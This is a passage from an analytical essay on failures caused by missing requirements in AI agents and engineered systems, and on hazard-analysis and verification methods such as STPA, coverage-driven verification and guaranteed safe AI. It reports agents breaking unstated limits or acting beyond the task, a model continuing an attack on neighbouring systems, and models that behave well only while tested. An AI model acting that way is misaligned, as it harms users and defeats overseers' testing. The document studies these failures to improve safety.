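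Newer models do better, though unevenly. In replays of a single step, Opus 5 declined to continue Mythos 5's plan every time but almost never declined to continue the internal research model's attack on neighbouring systems.

#### How often models ask

In ordinary use, Claude does stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13% of its stops, and seeking approval before an action for 11%. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The records also cannot show how often it should have asked but did not.

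Controlled tests can, because researchers remove the information themselves, but their results are much less encouraging. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time. When simply asked to answer, they nearly always did. Even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, so recognising a gap and acting on it are evidently separate abilities.

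The same pattern appears in agents that search the web and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions, such as the period or place they concerned. The three agents they tested mostly failed to notice, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. Their answers met the original need less well, but the accuracy of their citations did not change significantly, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

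Asking for clarification can matter more when an agent changes things. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code project. They varied how clearly the instruction named the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. In 27–46% of all runs, the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required. It asked a question in 1.7–44.5% of runs.

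Ji and colleagues found that agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but greater potential damage hardly changed whether they acted (65.5% of runs with contained consequences and 64.0% with far-reaching ones). The researchers suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something specific to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone does not point to a missing fact. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and the researchers had switched off the usual confirmation of each action.

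#### Gaps that leave no trace

This explanation matters because instructions that lack a requirement often still look clear. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with different information removed or made vague.

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
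| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits on permitted actions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually got stuck when the goal was missing, which gave them a reason to ask. When the limits were missing, they finished as often as before but broke those limits nearly every time. Huang and colleagues estimated that giving complete instructions to every agent that asked would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3 where the limits were missing.

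The test is harsh because it penalises agents for breaking rules that nobody had told them about, although some of the rules protected credentials or private profiles, which a careful person might have left alone without instruction. But the result is relevant because the other cases also lacked explicit instructions. Cruise's taxi had no requirement to look for a person underneath it, and the prompts in the Claude tests did not say which systems were off limits.

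Greater ability may not close this gap by itself. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent should act on one and decline or ask on the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and success was largely independent of general skill at tasks. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that they could not rebook it, and only then reported the problem. In 37% of the pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started using its tools, so asking a question at the start would not have been enough.

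#### Teaching models to ask, and the price

Developers can train agents to ask when instructions are vague. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague or clear. Asking also helps when somebody answers. In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues removed two pieces of information from tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could otherwise complete, and its success rate fell to 38.7%. The rate rose to 80.6% when the model had a tool for questioning a simulated user.

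But questions take people's time. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many and Gemini models too few. Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees had found much more usable, which had been trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The penalty was only one of the differences between the versions, so it may not explain Mythos 5's recklessness, but the choice shows that a developer can have a commercial reason to discourage questions.

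People are not a high standard for clarifying ambiguity, either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous references and preferred to act on an assumption, while language models sometimes did ask.

A better-aligned model would therefore prevent some of these failures, particularly where it can detect that information is missing and can reach a person who knows the answer. It would not prevent those in which the record looks complete, as when an export program turned a blank allergy field into "none known". Asking a person does not guarantee a right answer either. Waymo's vehicle sent a query about whether the bus had active signals, and a person wrongly answered no. Insisting that a truly capable and aligned system would have detected all of these problems makes the objection true by definition and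 gives developers nothing to test.

### A check against hindsight

In hindsight, an investigator can blame almost any accident on a missing requirement. If that explanation always fits, the second class is meaningless, so investigators need a test that could show the explanation is wrong.

One check is to ask whether a person could have derived the requirement from facts on record before the event. The investigator sets a date before the failure, lists what the documents of the time contained, and reasons from those facts alone. For Mars Polar Lander the facts were these:

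1. A leg can set off its touchdown sensor as it unfolds (a leg test in June 1997).
2. The legs unfold at about 1,500 metres (the plan for the descent).
3. The software starts to read the sensors before the lander enters the atmosphere (the system-level requirements).
4. Two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor count as a landing, and the engines then stop (the programmers' specification).

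A reading from 1,500 metres could therefore stop the engines unless something prevents it, so the software needs a rule that no early reading may affect the decision. This reasoning does not depend on the loss of the lander. The requirement was missing in the full sense, even though different people knew the four facts.

The result is less clear for the spacecraft blinded by debris. A requirement to tolerate that particular outflow fails the check, while one to tolerate any temporary loss of vision passes. But the same reasoning leads to similar requirements for every other instrument, for losses of every length and for several losses at once, and no project could implement and test them all.

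The check therefore needs a second condition, that the facts single out the requirement from the many others the same reasoning would support. The lander's rule meets this condition because it addresses a signal that engineers had already observed. The debris rule does not, so it is fairer to call it late than missing. Prokop similarly distinguished aerospace incidents in which somebody could have known of the missing code from the "unknown-unknowns".

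Hindsight can still bias the choice of facts. Someone who knows how the lander probably failed will pick out the 1997 leg test from thousands of pages. A stricter investigator would give the old documents to engineers who did not know the outcome and see whether they found the requirement. Even if a requirement passes, that shows only that somebody could have derived it, not that anyone was careless.

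### How far ten failures can represent the rest

All ten cases in the table are failures that somebody wrote about in detail. Investigators write longer reports about strange failures than about ordinary faults, so the table probably exaggerates how often sound parts combine into a system that fails. Six of the ten rows have a plain "no" under W, but that proportion can't be used to estimate how often false assumptions cause failures.

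JPL's anomaly reports are a partial corrective, because operators filed them for any surprise, harmful or not. In Lutz and Mikulski's count, newly discovered requirements, interactions or misunderstandings made up 20% of the test reports and 13% of the critical flight reports. Treating the reports as random samples gives plausible ranges for the underlying shares of 16% to 25% in testing and 9% to 19% in flight. Even at 25%, about three quarters of the anomalies would have other causes, many of them faults that verification is meant to find.

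The correction also has limits. JPL's categories do not match the four classes, and a report of an operator's confusion may involve no false statement in W. Most importantly, spacecraft teams write careful specifications and test against them, but chatbot developers cannot specify most of what a chatbot may be asked to do. The shares for AI systems could be higher or lower, and nobody has published a comparable count.

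A biased sample can still refute a general claim. A single aircraft that met its specification, served a sound requirement and still ran off the runway shows that Boehm's two questions, read narrowly, are incomplete. The bias matters when a company decides how to divide its effort, and the JPL figures are a reason to keep most of the ordinary testing.

### Systems that deceive their testers

A model that behaves well only while people are testing it doesn't fit any of the four classes. It violates its specification, so the answer to the second question is "no", but it passes the tests that should reveal this. Hollander sets strategic deception apart from bug-like failures for the same reason.

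A deceptive system may change its behaviour in response to a better search for faults. In the four classes, the fault stays the same while people search for it, so a better search is more likely to find it. Users' approval of GPT-4o did not change in order to mislead OpenAI, and the load on the A320's left wheels did not depend on whether an engineer was looking. One could force deception into the first class by saying that the testers falsely assumed that behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use, since GPT-4o's user tests also rested on a false assumption, but this difference would remain.

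None of the ten cases tests this possibility. The Claude incidents were the most likely to show it, but Anthropic found no attempt in them to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

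## Methods that look for these failures

Engineers in aviation, chip design and other fields already search for false assumptions, missing requirements and gaps between parts, and several people now propose using their methods on AI. One method examines the commands that people and machines give each other. Others examine the conditions of use, look for untested situations, or check whether assumptions hold while the system runs. A newer proposal, guaranteed safe AI, would turn the whole satisfaction argument into a mathematical proof.

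### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not any part breaks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first list the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what commands whom and what feedback returns. Next they look for ways each command could be unsafe, and finally they work out scenarios that would cause each unsafe command.

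For the hospital's agent, the losses include a drug injuring a patient and a patient suffering for lack of a drug. The matching hazards are an active order for a drug the patient is allergic to (H1) and a patient without a drug they need (H2). In the control structure, the agent sends orders to the pharmacy and gets feedback about patients from the nurses, through the records and the export program. The analysts can now check the command "order this drug" against the four ways a command can be unsafe in STPA.

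| The command is | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent never orders a drug that the patient needs | H2 |
| Given | The agent orders penicillin for an allergic patient | H1 |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent orders before a nurse has asked about allergies | H1 |
| Given for too long or too short a time | The agent keeps renewing an order after the patient has reacted | H1 |

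To explain the penicillin order, the analysts examine the agent's picture of the patient, the feedback behind that picture, and what happens to the order afterwards. They might write down three scenarios:

- The export program turns a blank field into "none known".
- The nurses have stopped asking about allergies.
- The agent orders a safe drug, and the pharmacy substitutes penicillin.

Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as that the export program must pass blanks on unchanged.

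The example only illustrates the method, because anyone who already knows the hospital's faults can find them this way. An analyst who thought of the export program as mere file transfer and left it off the diagram would probably miss the first scenario. STPA also involves no measurement. It can lead analysts to suspect that the records are incomplete, but somebody still has to audit them.

Some evidence comes from ordinary software. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done beforehand. This suggests that the engineers found faults that Google's usual practice had missed, although they may have benefited from hindsight. The study does not show that STPA is better than other systematic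 methods, and Mylius acknowledges that these might reach similar results.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they based on real companies' public documents. One unsafe command was a shutdown order that came after the agent had already done harm. This could happen even if everyone followed the procedure correctly, for example because the safety team was waiting for approval or the warning was still in a queue.

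They also used two related methods. In one, they checked the companies' published safety frameworks for missing responsibilities, and found a named authority that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it. In the other, they looked for harm that could build up from ordinary variations in work. For example, reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they may confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging what the code does.

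Carlucci and colleagues rejected several older hazard analyses for this task. Fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part could fail, both focus on failures of individual parts. Hazard and operability studies assume well-defined steps with a clear design intent. Khlaaf similarly objects that engineers developed the first two methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design.

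These are arguments from principle, and neither work tests the rival methods on the same system. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm their findings, and they expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams. They also used a language model to generate many of their candidate scenarios. Their STPA analysis therefore identified plausible faults for AI companies to look for, but it does not establish that any of them exists.

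### Operational design domains

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system's designers expect it to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposes that people who build or deploy other AI systems write one too. They would record the field of use, the people involved, how harm could arise, the protected groups the system might affect, and the assets at risk. They would then assess the risks of each intended use separately.

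The hospital might restrict its agent to patients whom a nurse has asked about allergies during the current stay, and to hours when a nurse can confirm orders. This changes the role of W, because the engineers now claim only that the agent is safe where the record is complete, and no longer that every record is complete. Somebody has to keep the agent away from the other patients.

Stating a limit does not enforce it. The A320 at Warsaw landed with a tailwind of 18 knots, although its operating limit was 10. A hazard can also occur well within the stated conditions. Cruise's taxi was on an ordinary city street, which any description of a city taxi's intended operating area would have included.

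General-purpose models are harder to describe because people use them for so many things. Khlaaf's sample list has 17 fields of use and nine roles for a person who supervises or corrects the system, which makes 153 combinations. Khlaaf doesn't want developers to start by assessing a model for every conceivable task, and notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. But a developer who sells a model to everyone can't name all its uses. Much of the work would fall to the hospital or law firm that deploys it, which knows the use but usually not how the developer trained the model.

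Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, since engineers design how a model learns and not what it learns. Khlaaf thinks operational design domains have worked well for automated vehicles and argues by analogy for extending them to general-purpose models, but the proposal includes no trial on such a model.

### Coverage-driven verification

Testers who follow ISO 21448 search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, and they also need to know where they have already looked. Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016) compares bugs to stones hidden in a large box and tests to arrows shot through it. If testers suspect there are stones in two small corners of the box, they might aim 30% of their arrows at each corner and spread the other 40% over the rest of the box, in case they are wrong.

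In coverage-driven verification, testers choose which features of a situation to vary and divide each into a few values. For the hospital's agent, these features might include the state of the allergy field, the way the order names the drug, and whether another agent is treating the same patient. Each combination of values is called a "bucket". A program generates situations, checkers flag bad behaviour, and the testers count the tests in each bucket to see which combinations have not been tried.

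Ten dimensions with four values each give 4^10, or 1,048,576, full combinations. Testers can start with pairs of dimensions instead. There are 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, so 720 buckets, and every test falls into 45 of them at once. If the generator picks all values at random with equal probability, the expected number of empty buckets after 100 tests is

720 × (15/16)^100 ≈ 1.1.

The 100 tests cover pairs well for little effort. But a fault that needs three particular values together has a 21% chance, (63/64)^100, of escaping all of them, and the record of pairs would not reveal it.

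Yoav Hollander's proposal for alignment, *Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026), starts from an Anthropic result. Anthropic had found that training Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories of AI characters reasoning under pressure reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of more than three. Hollander suggests using one map of buckets to decide which stories to write and which tests to run. These are Hollander's illustrative figures:

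| Temptation | AI's role | Planned tests completed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The chief executive has the lowest failure rate, but testers have run less than a quarter of the tests they planned for it. An average over all three rows would hide this.

When a test fails, developers vary the situation to find how far the fault extends, train the model on the whole region, and test again. Hollander's hardest case is an AI chief executive that quietly fixes prices with a competitor. If nobody has thought of price-fixing, there is no bucket for it and no checker to flag it. The record of untested situations therefore covers only the dimensions that somebody has thought of. An AI chief executive could go into any kind of business, so new dimensions would keep appearing,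 and Hollander calls this perhaps the hardest problem. Developers could reduce the problem after release by recording which situations the model meets and adding them to the map.

Random variation also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, though Hollander does not expect this to work against a capable model that is already deceptive.

Foretellix says the method is standard in chip verification and common in work on automated vehicles. Widespread use is some evidence of value, though Foretellix sells such tools. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, from another vendor, Antithesis, offers more specific evidence. Antithesis runs long simulations of software on many servers, and it reports bugs in programs that implement Raft, a way of keeping several computers' records in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, so generated tests can evidently find faults that remain after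 people have checked a design. For alignment, Hollander calls the proposal "A methodology import argument, not a result".

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

The hospital could detect that its nurses had stopped asking about allergies by monitoring the share of patients with a listed allergy. Suppose 20% of patients have one allergy each. When the share of missing entries rises from 2% to 10%, the share of patients with a listed allergy falls from 19.6% to 18%. In a month with 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves that figure by about 1.3 percentage points, so the hospital could easily overlook the fall. With 10,000 patients, chance typically moves it by 0.4 points, and the fall would stand out. Asking a small sample of patients again would probably reveal the problem sooner.

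A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and a program that relies on this figure is making a domain assumption. The unzip program checks the figure against the actual size of the file before setting memory aside, but a newer program, lean-zip, did not. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its decompression reverses its compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer had Claude attack it with more than 105 million generated inputs. One 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. The agents had not verified the part of the program that reads the recorded size.

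The check in unzip protects against a fault that lean-zip's proof did not cover, but unzip's programmers first had to realise that the stated size could be false. Nobody can write a monitor for an assumption they haven't noticed. A monitor can also fail by checking the wrong thing. Mars Polar Lander's software checked its touchdown sensors at 40 metres and found them working, but it did not check whether the touchdown signal it had already stored was true.

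The system then needs a safe response when a check fails. A program can refuse to open a file, but an aircraft already on a short runway has fewer options. The ZIP example shows that such a check can work, but not how many faults run-time checks would catch that other methods miss.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. They propose a family of approaches, each with three components that correspond roughly to the letters of the satisfaction argument.

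| Component | What it does | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | W |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | R, as far as it concerns safety |
| Verifier | Proves that the AI meets the safety specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not | The check that W, M, P ⊢ R |

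Despite its name, the safety specification corresponds to R, not S, because it concerns outcomes in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, which is what S describes. The AI itself can be a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe.

Like the verification theorems of Russell and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, so a proof that assumes complete allergy records does not protect a patient whose record is incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. In the hospital's invented figures, missing allergies make about one order in 1,000 harmful. If each order is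 a step, the proof holds for all 1,000 orders with probability at least 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Somebody has to compare the records with the patients to estimate ε.

Verified software shows the same weakness in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with computer-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the code connecting the verified part to its surroundings, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. One system relied on the network not losing or duplicating messages, but sent them in a way that allows both. As a result, a user could see a reply but not the message it answered.

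Fonseca and colleagues also searched the verified protocols themselves for more than eight months and found no bugs, whereas comparable unverified systems had many. The proofs had eliminated the kind of fault they covered. They then built a tool to test the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that its users should be able to monitor its assumptions at run time. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger to humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Even if that is true, people might not be able to understand or check such a model. They make a stronger argument last, which is that every safety method relies on assumptions about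 the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

#### Progress since 2024

AI agents can now produce computer-checked proofs of theorems as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, but world models have improved more slowly. The *Singapore Consensus* described models that are sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which agents learn world models with a measurable error, and outlines a research plan for agents that would detect and correct departures from their specifications. Yu's review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

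Dalrymple directed a programme on this idea at ARIA, a British public research agency. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were likely to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. It would concentrate instead on verification tools, perhaps beginning with a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

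By May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely (*Safeguarded AI*). Ammann also expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which they will need to audit. The programme plans tools for this, including run-time checks of whether new observations fit the mathematical model. There is good evidence that proof removes faults from ordinary software that other methods leave behind, but nobody has yet shown a comparable result for an AI system acting in an open world.

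### Can anyone write the specification?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering fields and write detailed specifications. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this cannot work for artificial general intelligence. Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm built a sensor package for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere, and they knew exactly what each part had to measure, how often, and how accurately.

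Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs companies as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it could work out things its owners could not have written down.

Byrnes, who does not claim to be an expert on high-reliability engineering, calls its practices the "bare minimum" for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation, and says that AI developers will have to find some equivalent. The specification might describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

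A commenter who knew Leveson's work replied that engineers can specify the outcomes they don't want, and the states that could lead to them, without specifying everything a system does. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they design the system so that the device is never outside in a thunderstorm. Byrnes had already considered a similar suggestion, that an AI company founder needs only prohibitions such as "don't break the law". A capable AI might find loopholes in the wording of any list, and nobody knows how to ensure it follows the spirit of even one rule.

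Another commenter suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Engineers can predict how the car will behave in the rain only if they understand it well enough, and Byrnes thinks nobody understands AI that well.

The two sides are partly discussing different steps. Engineers can use STPA to list unwanted outcomes without a full account of what the AI should do, so Byrnes's objection does little to weaken STPA as a way of finding hazards. The objection is more serious for guaranteed safe AI, whose verifier needs a formal definition of every outcome that counts as harm. It also affects coverage-driven verification, because a checker has to recognise bad behaviour in situations that nobody has imagined.
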